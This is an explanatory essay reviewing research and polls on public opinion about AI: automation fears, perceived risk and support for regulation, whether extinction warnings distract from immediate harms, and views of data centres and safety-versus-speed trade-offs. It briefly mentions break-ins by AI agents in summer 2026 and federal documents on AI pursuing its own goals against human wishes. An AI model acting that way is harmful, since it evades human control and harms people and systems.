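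People can also have AI as a manager. In an experiment that began in February 2023, researchers told some American workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs, that an algorithm had chosen their task, and others that a member of staff had. Workers who thought an algorithm had chosen were less satisfied with their task and put in less effort. But they were no more or less willing than the others to let algorithms make government decisions, such as where to send police patrols.

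### What earlier research on automation found

Before ChatGPT, many political scientists expected workers who feared automation to want more help from the state as a form of insurance. Experiments gave this idea little support. The Berkman Klein Center's *No rage against machines* (2019) summarises three experiments in which Zhang made people more aware of automation at work. Their support for policies to prepare workers did not rise. According to Haslberger and colleagues, Zhang's information changed people's factual beliefs about the risk of automation, but neither general information nor information about particular jobs changed their policy preferences.

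Information can have an average effect of zero when it changes people's views in opposite directions. Arntz, Blesse and Doerrenberg (2024) gave people in the United States and Germany scientific findings on automation's likely effects on the labour market. On average, this reduced their concerns. The effect on their policy preferences was positive for some people and negative for others, depending on what they had believed beforehand.

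Suppose researchers tell people that automation will eliminate one job in ten. Someone who expected one in two will worry less, and may see less need for a bigger safety net. Someone who expected no losses will worry more. If there are equal numbers of both, average support for a bigger safety net may stay the same even though everyone has changed their mind. Researchers can find such changes only if they ask people what they expect before giving them the information.

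Other researchers did find effects on policy preferences. In *The Impact of Fear of Automation*, Golin and Rauh told American workers how likely people in their occupation were to lose their jobs, and this changed how much taxation and government support the workers wanted. This may be because the information was personally relevant, but Zhang's job-specific information had no such effect. Haslberger and colleagues also describe an experiment in Spain by Gallego and colleagues (2022), in which information about the risks of new technology increased support for slowing technological change but not for compensating those who lost out.

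Later results match Zhang's only in part. Menon and Zhang's forecasts also raised concern without changing policy preferences. This included preferences about limits to automation, which the Spanish experiment had affected. Support for regulation rose slightly in the news-framing and environmental experiments. Researchers who ask only about benefits or retraining could miss people who would rather slow the technology down than receive help after losing a job to it.

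### People who see high risk also want stricter rules

Surveys show a clearer link between perceived risk and policy preferences than experiments do. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026) surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025. People who saw AI as a high risk were more likely to agree that it needs regulation, even after adjusting for age, education, income, political ideology and other characteristics.

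The same survey included a conjoint experiment, in which respondents chose between hypothetical proposals for regulating AI in the workplace, policing or warfare. The researchers randomly varied whether each proposal aimed at innovation or safety, whether it put governments or companies in charge, and whether it worked at national or international level. On average, respondents chose a proposal 12 percentage points more often when it aimed at safety. In China the difference was not statistically significant. People who saw AI as risky, unpredictable or likely to affect them personally had a stronger preference for safety.

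*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) found a similar association in a nationally representative American survey from 2023. People who perceived more risk were more likely to support slowing AI development and banning some advanced systems. People who trusted the government more also wanted more regulation, and people who trusted AI companies more wanted less, but Lundgren and Tallberg found neither association. The link between perceived risk and support for regulation appeared in both surveys, so it looks more reliable than the links between trust and support for regulation.

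Neither survey shows that making people more worried would make them want stricter rules. Lundgren and Tallberg randomised the proposals, so their experiment is good evidence that a safety aim makes a proposal more popular. But they did not randomise how risky people thought AI was, so their claim that perceptions of risk "shape" preferences goes further than the data allow. Generally cautious people may see more danger in AI and also prefer more rules for everything from food to aircraft. Others may dislike technology companies, want the government to restrain them, and rate AI as dangerous because it fits that opinion.

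The reading experiments are some evidence that perceived harm increases support for regulation, because texts that made AI look more harmful also raised that support. But those texts may have affected policy preferences in more than one way. An article about surveillance can increase a reader's sense of danger and also give her a specific reason to want a law against it. Researchers could test this by giving one group evidence of danger and another group the same evidence with an argument for regulation.

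### Do the effects last, and would real news have them?

Most of these researchers questioned people straight after the treatment, but those who ran the Mechanical Turk experiment surveyed workers again four to seven days later. As part of their paid work, some of the workers had rated the tone of eight expert comments on AI, while others had rated comments on fashion. In each AI set, seven of the eight comments leaned the same way, either for or against the technology.

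The effects were still there a few days later. Compared with people who had read about fashion, those who had read mostly favourable comments were 12 percentage points more likely to support using AI to decide where to step up enforcement against illegal construction, and those who had read mostly critical comments were 8 points less likely. Views on parole and other punishments hardly changed. Of the 2,375 workers invited, 1,502 completed the final survey, but the main results held when the researchers made different assumptions about people who dropped out midway. A few days is a short time compared with an election campaign, and we cannot tell from these experiments how much of the effect remains after several months.

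Respondents may also guess what the researchers want and try to oblige. The Mechanical Turk researchers made this difficult by sending the final survey from an apparently different employer, as a study of unrelated topics. The comments did not change opinions about gun purchases or quotas for women on company boards, so they had not made people more agreeable in general. In the environmental experiment, the text on AI's energy use lowered respondents' opinion of AI's environmental effects but did not make them prefer an ordinary thermostat to an AI-enabled one, so they were not simply giving the obvious answer to every question. The Harvard survey is more vulnerable to this objection because its respondents had just heard the arguments and were answering the same questions for the second time.

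The objection that the treatments are stronger than real news is harder to answer. Outside an experiment, someone can ignore a 400-word article about AI, or read another that contradicts it. Bingaman and colleagues' single sentence is closer to what people see when they scroll past a headline, and it made a difference of only 3 points. But real coverage can repeat a message for months, which no single treatment does. The experiments are therefore better evidence of how people react once they have read something than of how a typical week of news affects the public.

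In early 2023 the Mechanical Turk study found no significant difference between Democrats and Republicans in their views on using AI in government. The researchers warned that people might become less open to new information once parties took sides. By August 2026 Democrats were much more likely than Republicans to oppose data centres. If that division spreads to AI regulation, the same articles may change fewer minds than they did in 2023 or 2024.

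## Whether talk of extinction draws concern away from immediate harms

Existential risk from AI drew wide public attention in 2023, after two warnings. In March more than 2,000 people, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the businessman Elon Musk, signed a letter asking developers to pause training of the most powerful AI systems for at least six months. In May hundreds of researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement that said reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Critics argued that such warnings drew attention away from harms AI was already causing, a claim known as the distraction hypothesis.

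### The case for the hypothesis

Three days after the March letter, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell published a reply through the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR, 2023). They wrote that it was dangerous for people to distract themselves with a fantasised utopia or apocalypse, and that the letter ignored the exploitation of workers, the spread of synthetic media and the concentration of power in a few hands. In May, Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), two professors at the Oxford Internet Institute, urged people to focus on the problems of today. In June, the editors of *Nature* told readers to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday", a demand that *Big bang, low bar* later disputed. Even before the warnings, some of the specialists interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* had said that stories about superintelligence might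 distract from pressing issues.

The critics thought that the public, regulators and the press all had limited attention. Dylan Baker, an engineer at DAIR, said in Popular Science's *Big Tech's latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same* that talk of extinction distracted the public and regulators. An article in The Conversation criticised the press for giving the March letter more attention than two Canadian letters from artists and civil liberties groups. In Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, Alex Hanna and Bender argued that AI companies used research about imaginary scenarios to misdirect regulators.

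Together, these complaints amount to a claim that AI harms compete for news coverage and legislative time, which is stronger than the claim that frightened people forget about bias. Both are limited, and extinction is a dramatic subject with famous spokespeople, so it may take up coverage and time that would otherwise have gone to wrongful arrests or deepfake pornography. Legislators may then write rules for future systems while companies continue to sell the current ones.

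Talk of extinction could take institutions' time away from immediate harms without making anyone worry less about those harms. Suppose a town council spends most of a two-hour meeting on a flood that might come in fifty years. The residents care as much about potholes as before, but the council runs out of time to discuss them. To test the hypothesis fully, researchers would therefore have to study institutions as well as opinions.

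### What Hoes and Gilardi tested

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the effect on individuals in three preregistered online experiments in 2024. The experiments involved 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. All 10,800 participants came from Prolific, a website where people take part in research for pay, and nobody took part twice. The samples were balanced for gender and political ideology.

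Three groups of participants each read five headlines with short opening texts. One group read about AI's existential risks, one about its immediate harms and one about its benefits. A fourth group, the control, read no headlines. The researchers had used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the tone the same across topics.

Participants then rated different outcomes of AI. In February they rated AI's "capability", meaning how likely AI was to cause a harm or be able to cause it, from 1 to 5. Hoes and Gilardi came to think this question mixed up how probable a harm was with how serious it would be. In May participants instead rated how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be if it happened, both from 1 to 10. In June they rated capability, likelihood and impact, using both the 5-point and 10-point scales for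 capability.

The table gives the average effect of the existential-risk headlines.

| What participants rated | Experiment and scale | Change in average rating | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harms | February, 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.005 |
| | June, 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | June, 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms | February, 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.005 |
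| | June, 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | June, 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | May, 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | June, 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harms | May, 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | June, 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The p-values are adjusted because Hoes and Gilardi had preregistered 69 hypotheses, and with so many tests a few would probably look significant by chance.

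The headlines made AI seem more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 6% or 7% of the five-point scale's range. They did not reliably lower any rating of immediate harms. The only sign of distraction was in the May experiment, where people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower, but this difference narrowly missed the 5% significance threshold after adjustment. In the larger June experiment, the same rating rose slightly.

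The margin of error on the June experiment's impact rating, calculated from the published p-value, is about 0.3 points. The true effect could plausibly be anything from a fall of 0.2 to a rise of 0.4. The experiment could therefore have missed a small fall, but a large distraction effect is unlikely, at least in that sample.

A small fall is harder to rule out, because the simple average of the May and June results is a fall of about 0.15 points on the ten-point scale. The two experiments also differed in ways that might matter. Half the participants in May were British, and each person rated one randomly chosen statement about each kind of outcome, whereas in June everyone rated every statement.

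In June, all four groups rated immediate harms well above existential ones for capability and likelihood, but about equally for impact. It is odd that people consider human extinction no more significant than biased decisions or lost jobs. Many may have scored every harm so high that they could not rate extinction much higher. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Gilardi says that people are "much more worried" about present risks. But none of the three questions asked how worried they were, and the likelihood question covered only the next ten years. Someone who expects a catastrophe in 2045 could be very worried and still give it a low score for likelihood. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) does support Gilardi's reading, since it also reports that harms close to daily life raise more concern.

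### Ratings without trade-offs

These ratings have the same weakness as closed poll questions, because people can score every harm highly without choosing between them. Hoes and Gilardi also asked participants in the first two experiments to rank outcomes, which forces a choice, but in their article they judge the distraction hypothesis by the ratings.

The control group also does not represent ordinary readers well. Its members read nothing about AI during the experiment, so comparing them with the existential-risk group shows the effect of reading about extinction in addition to what people already know. The distraction hypothesis concerns people who read about extinction instead of immediate harms. Comparing the existential-risk group with the group that read about immediate harms would test this more closely, because the difference would include the effect of whatever people failed to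 learn about bias or job loss.

The experiments are also more than two years old. In early 2024 most people could treat loss of control over AI as a hypothetical future event. Since the break-ins by AI agents in the summer of 2026, a headline about AI escaping control may read like news of an immediate harm. People may no longer separate the two kinds of risk as clearly as they did in 2024.

### Do worries about AI rise together?

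Some people reject the distraction hypothesis and think that concern about one AI harm increases concern about others. For example, a reader who learns that leading scientists fear extinction may trust AI companies less in general, and so take reports of biased software more seriously.

There is suggestive evidence that talk of extinction raises concern about immediate harms. In February the existential-risk headlines raised the rating of AI's capability to cause immediate harms by 0.18 points, almost two-thirds as much as they raised the existential rating. The June estimates were also positive but smaller, and not significant after adjustment. In the environmental experiment by Brodeur and colleagues, reading about AI's energy use also lowered people's opinion of AI's effect on humanity. But that experiment shows an immediate harm affecting a general judgment, while the distraction hypothesis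 is about the opposite direction.

People seem to have separate worries about AI's existential and immediate risks rather than one general fear. When Hoes and Gilardi used factor analysis, which finds groups of answers that tend to go together, the two kinds of risk fell into separate groups. The two worries could still increase each other, but this result makes it less likely that any bad news about AI raises every worry equally.

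Brauner and Chan make a version of this argument about policy in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*. They say that addressing AI's current problems could help prevent extinction. For example, if regulators make a company test its systems and publish the results, the tests may reveal evidence of both discrimination and dangerous capabilities. Even DAIR, in its reply to the March letter, agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarks that help people recognise synthetic media.

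The two aims can also conflict. A government that feared catastrophe might license only a few companies to build the most powerful systems, and so worsen the concentration of power that DAIR complained about. Whether policies for the two aims reinforce each other depends on which policies people propose, and researchers cannot determine this by surveying how worried people are.

### News coverage

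Extinction has taken up a small share of the news about AI's harms. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) analysed English-language articles published in 27 countries between January 2022 and October 2024. Of the 16,312 articles that reported negative effects of AI, 7.2% mentioned existential risks, while 25.3% mentioned economic risks, 18.5% deception and manipulation, 13.6% privacy and 13.0% discrimination. An article could count towards several categories.

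These shares limit how much coverage of existential risks could have displaced coverage of other harms over the whole period. About 1,180 articles mentioned existential risks. Even if each had replaced an article about another harm, the other harms would have lost only about 7% of their possible coverage. The figures are approximate because an AI model sorted the articles, and in the researchers' check of 1,060 examples, it put about 15% in clearly wrong categories.

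However, an average over almost three years can hide a short period when extinction dominated the news. This may have happened in the weeks after the May 2023 statement, just when governments were deciding what to do about AI. Counting articles also gives a front-page story the same weight as a short item on the technology page. Allaham and colleagues did not report how the shares changed over time, so their data can't show whether stories about discrimination became rarer as stories about extinction became more common.

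Right-leaning outlets mentioned existential risks more often than left-leaning ones (9.1% against 6.8% of articles) and environmental risks less often (0.7% against 2.4%). This could be a slight sign of displacement, but right-leaning outlets may be less interested in the environment whatever they publish about extinction. The Canadian letters are weak evidence for a similar reason. Journalists might have preferred the March letter to the other two because Musk signed it, regardless of its subject.

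Journalists also seem less drawn to technical risks than researchers. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) compares news articles with academic papers on AI risk and finds that the news articles focus more on tangible social harms and give more attention to misinformation. If talk of extinction is drawing press attention away from present harms, it has not done so enough to make news coverage more speculative than the research.

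### The legislative agenda

*Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) examined 684 American federal documents about AI from January 2020 to January 2026, including bills, laws and executive orders. The researchers used an AI model to record which risks each document mentioned and whether it described measures against them in detail.

| Risk | Documents that mention it | Documents with detailed measures |
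|---|---|---|
| AI pursuing its own goals against human wishes | 38 | 10 |
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 123 | 40 |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 112 | 48 |
| Loss of privacy | 184 | 48 |
| Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation | 160 | 62 |
| Unfair discrimination | 87 | 37 |
| Greater inequality and worse jobs | 36 | 7 |
| Environmental harm | 38 | 2 |

Extinction does not dominate the federal agenda, judging by how often the documents mention each risk. Fewer than 6% mention AI that pursues its own goals, the risk closest to the extinction warnings of 2023. Privacy appears almost five times as often, and discrimination more than twice as often.

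The result is less clear if we count catastrophe more broadly. "Dangerous capabilities" includes skills such as deception and weapons development that could lead to mass harm, whether through human misuse or through AI acting against human wishes. These capabilities appear in more documents than discrimination does, and in over three times as many as inequality and jobs do. A supporter of the distraction hypothesis could argue that they drew attention away from workers. Hung and colleagues suggest another reason for the neglect: the many groups involved find it hard to agree on questions about who gains and who loses. That difficulty would exist even without warnings of extinction.

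Counting these documents is also a poor way to measure competition between issues. Any member of Congress can introduce a bill, so a bill about rogue AI doesn't prevent another member from introducing one about hiring software. Committee time and floor votes are much more limited, but Hung and colleagues counted proposals and enacted laws together. They didn't compare the years before and after 2023 either. Ideally, researchers would count hearings and votes each month and check whether those on immediate harms became less frequent after the warnings than the earlier trend would predict.

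President Biden's executive order on AI, issued in October 2023, required developers of the most powerful models to report the results of their safety tests. It also dealt with discrimination, privacy, fraud and AI's effects on workers. If warnings about extinction helped bring about the order, they also helped the causes of critics who say such warnings distract from immediate harms.

The AI safety summit that the British government held at Bletchley Park in November had a fixed agenda, so time spent on catastrophic risks was not available for other harms. Three of the four discussions of risk on its opening day dealt with misuse, unpredictable advances and loss of control, and only one with AI's wider effects on society. The organisers defended this by saying that other international bodies and national governments were already working on bias and misinformation, so these harms may not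 have received less attention overall.

According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, the House of Lords warned that exaggerated fears about human survival must not distract policymakers from more immediate issues, such as cyberattacks and child sexual exploitation material. The House also accepted that nobody could rule out a catastrophe.

Funding for work on present harms also continued. In November 2023, ten American foundations announced plans to spend a combined total of more than $200 million on making AI serve the public, with workers' rights and democracy among their priorities. Without the extinction warnings, they might have given more, or might never have made a joint announcement about AI.

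## How AI competes with the economy and other public concerns

Worries about AI, whether about extinction or lost jobs, compete for attention with other concerns, such as food prices and war in the Middle East. According to zero-sum agenda theory, the public as a whole can deal with only a few issues at a time. The "finite pool of worry" hypothesis suggests that each person may also have a limited capacity for worry. But AI could avoid this competition by becoming part of a concern that people already have.

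### A public agenda with few places

Zhu (1992), in *Issue Competition and Attention Distraction*, argued that one issue can rise on the public agenda only if another falls. An American network's evening news ran for about 22 minutes, excluding advertisements, and had room for 12 to 15 stories. The audience's attention was also limited, since people named four or five important issues at most on average, even when surveys let them name as many as they liked. That finding matters because a survey that accepts only one answer can make issues appear to compete, as one issue's percentage cannot rise unless another's falls.

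Zhu put the theory into an equation, which in words is:

change in the share of people naming an issue = b × (news about the issue × share naming other issues) − c × (news about other issues × share naming the issue)

The term after b is recruitment, in which stories about the issue win over people who were concerned about something else. The term after c is defection, in which stories about other issues draw away people who were concerned about this one. b and c measure how effective each kind of story is.

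Suppose 5% of all news is about AI, and that stories about AI recruit people as well as other stories do, so that b equals c. According to the equation, recruitment and defection then balance when 5% of people name AI as the country's most important problem. In Gallup's most important problem series, 1% or less do. If AI does get 5% of coverage, competition from other issues can't fully explain why so few people name it. Stories about AI must also be worse than others at making people think of it as the country's main problem, perhaps because many of them are about new products or share prices.

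Zhu tested his theory on the three issues that Americans named most often between June 1990 and April 1991: the federal budget deficit, the conflict in the Persian Gulf and the recession. He counted stories on the front page of the *New York Times* and on three networks' evening news over 48 weeks, and compared them with sixteen national polls. War news drew attention away from the deficit after Iraq invaded Kuwait in August, and deficit news drew attention away from the war around the federal government shutdown in October. But news about either of them increased concern about the recession. Zhu thought this was because reporters often speculated about what the war or the deficit would do to the economy.

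This was not a strong test. Zhu had only sixteen polls for 48 weeks, so he estimated public opinion for at least two-thirds of the weeks by drawing straight lines between polls. The three issues made up only about 40% of the answers, and he assumed people moved only among those three. He also counted four of the six relationships he examined as competitive, although two of the four were not statistically significant.

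A longer test supports him. Peng (2023) reports that the issues in Gallup's series from 1958 to 2020 mostly competed, and that the balance between competition and cooperation did not change over that period. CCR's *Peng and Zhu (2022) Unleashed an Agenda-setting Theory 3.0* (2022), an announcement from the research centre that Zhu directs, adds that he and Peng also considered whether issues coexist, and found that competition prevailed. Some of this competition may come from the survey format, since few respondents name more than one problem.

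### A finite pool of worry

The psychologist Elke Weber developed the idea of a finite pool of worry to explain why concern about the environment rises and falls. A man who fears losing his house may stop worrying about melting glaciers, even if he has heard nothing reassuring about them. Weber and the psychologist Lorraine Whitmarsh found signs of this after the 2008 recession, when people expressed more doubt that climate change was real or severe.

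Covid-19 allowed a better test, because it gave almost everyone a large new worry within weeks. *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19 on UK climate change perceptions* (Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues, 2021) surveyed the same 1,858 people in the United Kingdom in April 2019 and again in June 2020, during lockdown. The average answer did not change significantly on three of four questions about how serious climate change was. It fell by 0.1 on a five-point scale on the fourth, which was about the respondent's own family. People also became very slightly more convinced that climate change was real and that humans were causing it. In June 2020, 55% called climate change the bigger threat to the world's future and 33% said Covid-19.

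Meanwhile, people talked about climate change much less. In a collection of almost 124 million British tweets with location data, the share containing the word "climate" fell by more than half, from 0.145% in the year before the pandemic to 0.064% from March to August 2020.

Evensen and colleagues asked people how serious and how real they thought climate change was, which differs slightly from asking how much they worried about it. Sisco, Constantino and colleagues (2023), in *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry*, measured worry directly in the United States, Italy and China. As attention to Covid-19 and worry about it rose, attention to climate change fell but worry about it did not. They concluded that people may have a finite pool of *attention*, but that there is limited evidence for a finite pool of worry. This is some of the strongest evidence against the hypothesis, and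 Weber, who proposed it, was one of the researchers.

*A Finite Pool of Worry or a Finite Pool of Attention* (Sisco, Constantino and colleagues, 2020), an earlier presentation of the project, describes about 20,000 survey responses, three-quarters of them from people surveyed repeatedly. When a person's worry about Covid-19 rose, their worry about climate change tended to rise too. Because this compares each person with themselves over time, the pattern can't be explained only by some people being more anxious than others. But a common cause, such as losing a job, could still make someone more anxious about everything.

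The theory that attention is limited predicts that a war or a recession will reduce AI's share of news coverage, searches and answers to open poll questions. The theory that worry is limited predicts that the same events will also make people less worried when a pollster asks them about AI by name. The Covid studies support only the first prediction. Pew's series on concern and excitement about AI fits this pattern, though it is limited evidence. The share of adults who were more concerned than excited barely changed between 2025 and June 2026, even though the war with Iran began during that period. Similarly, Hoes and Gilardi found that headlines about extinction from AI did not reliably lower people's ratings of AI's immediate harms.

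A severe recession might displace worry about AI more easily than worry about climate change. Evensen and colleagues suggest that climate change had become a permanent part of many people's pool of worry by 2020, since opinions tend to become more stable as people get used to a subject. Many people have thought about AI for only a few years.

### Attaching AI to concerns people already have

AI could matter more to the public without overtaking the economy if people come to see it as part of the economy. As a separate issue, it still ranks low. Climate Power (2026), an American climate advocacy group, ranked forty issues using a "maxdiff" experiment, in which people repeatedly choose the most and least important items from short lists. AI came thirtieth. It was gaining importance faster than any other issue the group tracked, though an issue near the bottom has more room to rise.

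*Ascendant Public Opinion* (Egan, Konisky and Mullin, 2022) describes how a new concern can start as one example of a broader issue and then come to dominate it. Over three decades, news about the environment focused more and more on climate change, and climate change increasingly shaped how Americans thought about the environment in general. AI could similarly come to shape how people think about job security, electricity bills, children's wellbeing or the power of large companies.

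However, attaching a new issue to an older one may draw more attention to the older issue than to the new one. In Zhu's data, news about the war and the deficit led more people to name the recession as the country's biggest problem. In 2020, when attention to Covid-19 rose on Twitter and in the news, attention to the economy and unemployment also rose, while attention to climate change and terrorism fell. Stories about AI and redundancies might likewise lead more people to name jobs, rather than AI.

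An experiment could test whether concern about AI displaces concern about prices or becomes attached to it. Researchers would show a random half of a sample news that connects AI with electricity bills, then ask everyone to name the country's most important problem and explain their answer. If AI displaces prices, people who saw the news should be more likely than the others to name AI and less likely to name prices. If AI becomes attached to the older concern, they should be at least as likely to name prices and more likely to give AI as the reason. No experiment of this kind seems to have been published, and the existing evidence is indirect.

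Most of the evidence concerns data centres, and it conflicts. In November 2025 the political scientist Stephen Ansolabehere asked 1,000 Americans about four kinds of project in their area. According to the Salata Institute's *On data centers, local vibes matter more than electricity prices* (2026), support for a data centre averaged 0.51 on a scale from 0 (strong opposition) to 1 (strong support), compared with 0.37 for petrochemical plants, 0.57 for car factories and 0.61 for online-shopping warehouses. Ansolabehere concluded that people judge data centres as they judge other big industrial projects.

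The *Data Center Opinion Monitor* (2026), from the University of Virginia's National Security Institute, reached the opposite conclusion from an experiment comparing data centres with warehouses, nuclear power plants and landfills. People seemed to judge the other three on their own merits, but to judge a proposed data centre by their view of the whole AI industry. That would mean their views of data centres are attached to a concern about corporate power. But another attitude, such as a dislike of rapid change, could explain part of the link between people's views of data centres and of AI companies.

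Both conclusions may have been right when the surveys took place. The National Security Institute's *Data Center Opinion Project* (2026) estimated in June 2026 that about 20% of the public would support a local data centre, down from a little under half six months earlier. People may have begun to connect data centres with the AI industry during those months.

A survey from the summer of 2026 makes it less likely that opinions of data centres are just opinions of AI. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* reports that 61% of adults opposed new data centres in their area, 12 percentage points more than in February and March, while broader views of AI remained stable. If the two were the same, they should have moved together. People who dislike AI can still be more opposed to data centres at any given time, as the midterm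 exit poll also found, even if something else, such as electricity bills or local news, causes opposition to grow. The campaign against data centres had not made Americans noticeably more negative about AI by that summer.

There is less evidence about jobs and children. Trippenbach and colleagues tested messages on 1,063 people and found that in every demographic group, risks to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise people and existential risk had the least. This suggests that AI attracts more concern when a message connects it with something people already care about. The study doesn't show whether people then thought more about AI or more about their jobs and children.

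### Safety against speed, and against China

Surveys about AI policy often ask people to choose between two goals. The best-known example is Gallup's 2025 survey with the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American policy organisation. *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* (Vigers and Lall, 2025) reports that 80% of adults wanted the government to maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly. Only 9% preferred the fastest possible development with fewer rules, and 11% were unsure. Maintaining the rules was the choice of 88% of Democrats, 79% of Republicans and the same share of independents.

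The wording of Gallup's question probably raised support for this answer. It combined AI safety with data security, so people could choose it just to protect their bank details. It also referred to *maintaining* rules, which sounds less demanding than introducing new ones, and Gallup did not ask which rules people had in mind. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) found that 59% of Americans wanted strict regulation because of AI's risks, while 25% wanted minimal regulation to promote innovation. The difference from Gallup's result may partly reflect the year between the polls, but "strict" is also a stronger word than "maintain".

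Poll responses also depend on the alternatives offered. *The AI Safety Majority*, from the advocacy organisation AI Policy Institute, reports that voters preferred mandatory safety standards to no regulation by 78% to 8%, but to a ban on more powerful systems by only 66% to 21%. For local data centres, voters preferred building with safeguards to a flat ban by 47% to 38%. When the only alternative to a ban was a data centre with no AI-specific rules, most chose the ban. Quoting only that last result would make the public look much more hostile than it is.

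The conjoint experiment by Lundgren and Tallberg found a much narrower preference for safety over innovation. Its 12-point gap means people chose safety proposals about 56% of the time and innovation proposals about 44%. If the researchers varied each feature independently, both proposals had the same aim in half of the pairs, which pulls both figures towards 50%. When the aims differed, the safer proposal would have won about 62% of the time, a clear majority but far from 80% against 9%. People with high incomes, more education and professional or managerial jobs favoured safety less strongly than others. So the people most likely to influence policy may be somewhat keener on innovation than the public.

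Competition with China makes the choice harder, because many Americans care about staying ahead. Vigers and Lall report that 79% thought it important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. In Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), 77% called American leadership at least somewhat important, but only 43% called it very or extremely important. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to give one of those two stronger answers (54% against 34%), and people aged 65 or over were more likely to do so than those under 30 (56% against 26%).

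When surveys weigh AI safety against competition with China, most respondents usually favour safety. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) describes a Change Research survey of 2,702 registered voters, in which a majority wanted stricter AI rules even if China might take the lead. More Republicans favoured regulation than opposed it, though the margin was smaller than among Democrats. A survey by America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling group, found 66% in favour of limiting rapid AI development and 19% against limits. The group concluded that mentioning China could weaken support for restrictions, but that only a minority favoured rapid development even then.

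Party matters more when pollsters ask people to weigh competition with China against the local strain of data centres. According to Power 107's *Poll: Data center opposition more important than competition with China*, Trump voters were almost evenly divided, with 41% saying competing with China mattered most and 44% saying it was not worth the strain. Among Kamala Harris voters, the figures were 19% and 63%.

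### Tax revenue against power and water

A community must weigh a data centre's benefits against its drawbacks, and many people see both. In January 2026, Pew Research Center asked 8,512 adults what effects data centres have. The table shows their answers, as reported in *How Americans view data centers’ impact in key areas* (2026). Respondents not shown in the table said neither, were unsure or had never heard of data centres.

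| Effect on | Mostly bad | Mostly good |
|---|---|---|
| The environment | 39% | 4% |
| Home energy costs | 38% | 6% |
| Quality of life nearby | 30% | 6% |
| Local jobs | 15% | 25% |
| Local tax revenue | 12% | 23% |

More people expect drawbacks from data centres than expect benefits, and they also give the drawbacks more weight. In Route Fifty's *Water, electricity remain major data center concerns, survey says* (2026), 86% said the effect on local water was important in whether they would support a data centre, 85% said the same of electricity costs, and 61% of tax revenue. The gap was wider when Verasight's *What Americans weigh when a data center comes to town* (2026) asked what would be on people's minds, with 58.8% mentioning higher energy or water prices and 26.7% mentioning tax revenue.

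One reason may be that nobody receives the tax revenue as a separate payment. A household can see a higher electricity bill, but extra tax revenue may only mean that a school keeps a teacher it would otherwise have lost. In Pew's survey, 27% were unsure about the effect on tax revenue, more than for any other item.

Ansolabehere's results suggest that electricity prices matter less than people say. Those who expected a data centre to lower prices were 36 percentage points more likely to support one than those who expected higher prices. The estimated link fell by about half after he adjusted for what people expected about pollution, jobs, growth and quality of life. Expected quality of life had a link with support nearly three times as strong as any other factor's. But someone who opposes a data centre for any reason is likely to say that it would make life worse, so this question may partly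 measure opposition itself.

Support for data centres also depends on where they would be built. America Is All In (2026), a coalition that campaigns for climate action, found 43% in favour of building them in the United States and 34% against. For their own community, 35% were in favour and 44% against. Local support was lower even though tax revenue goes mainly to the places that host data centres, presumably because residents would also live with the noise and the demand for water.

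Virginia has an especially large number of data centres, and voters there have become less willing to give up tax revenue for them. The Spokesman-Review reports that support for tax breaks for data centres that create at least 1,000 jobs fell from 61% in 2023 to 37% in a later poll.

### What happens when the question names a price

If a council asks residents whether they want a new library, most will probably say yes. If it asks whether they want one for an extra £60 a year in tax, some will change their minds. The first question doesn't make them think about what they would give up, so the share who say yes to it overstates how many would pay.

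Gallup's question on safety has this weakness because it mentions slower development, but not how much slower, or what anyone would lose from the delay. Someone who fears for her job may even want AI to develop more slowly, so both halves of Gallup's answer would appeal to her and she would have no trade-off to make. The questions about China do name something that many people would be sorry to lose, but the loss would fall on the country as a whole, and few people can say what it would mean for their own household.

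In a poll reported in E&E News' *What do people know about data centers*, support for a local data centre halved when the question included a $10 increase in monthly energy bills. At $25 a month, only 39% of those likely to support a project still did so, and 48% of people who had at first been open to one said they would oppose it. At $50, opposition rose to almost 60%. These increases were hypothetical, and people may react differently to a real one that arrives gradually and has several causes.

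The National Security Institute asked more than 3,200 adults what price they would want for supporting a data centre, and concluded that public support was scarce and would be expensive to buy. People often demand more to accept a nuisance than they would pay to avoid it, and they may also name a high figure to say no. Neither survey measures what people would pay for AI safety. The closest comparison is climate policy, where the public also pays for protection against a future harm. E&E News notes that support for climate policies falls when survey questions include a cost.

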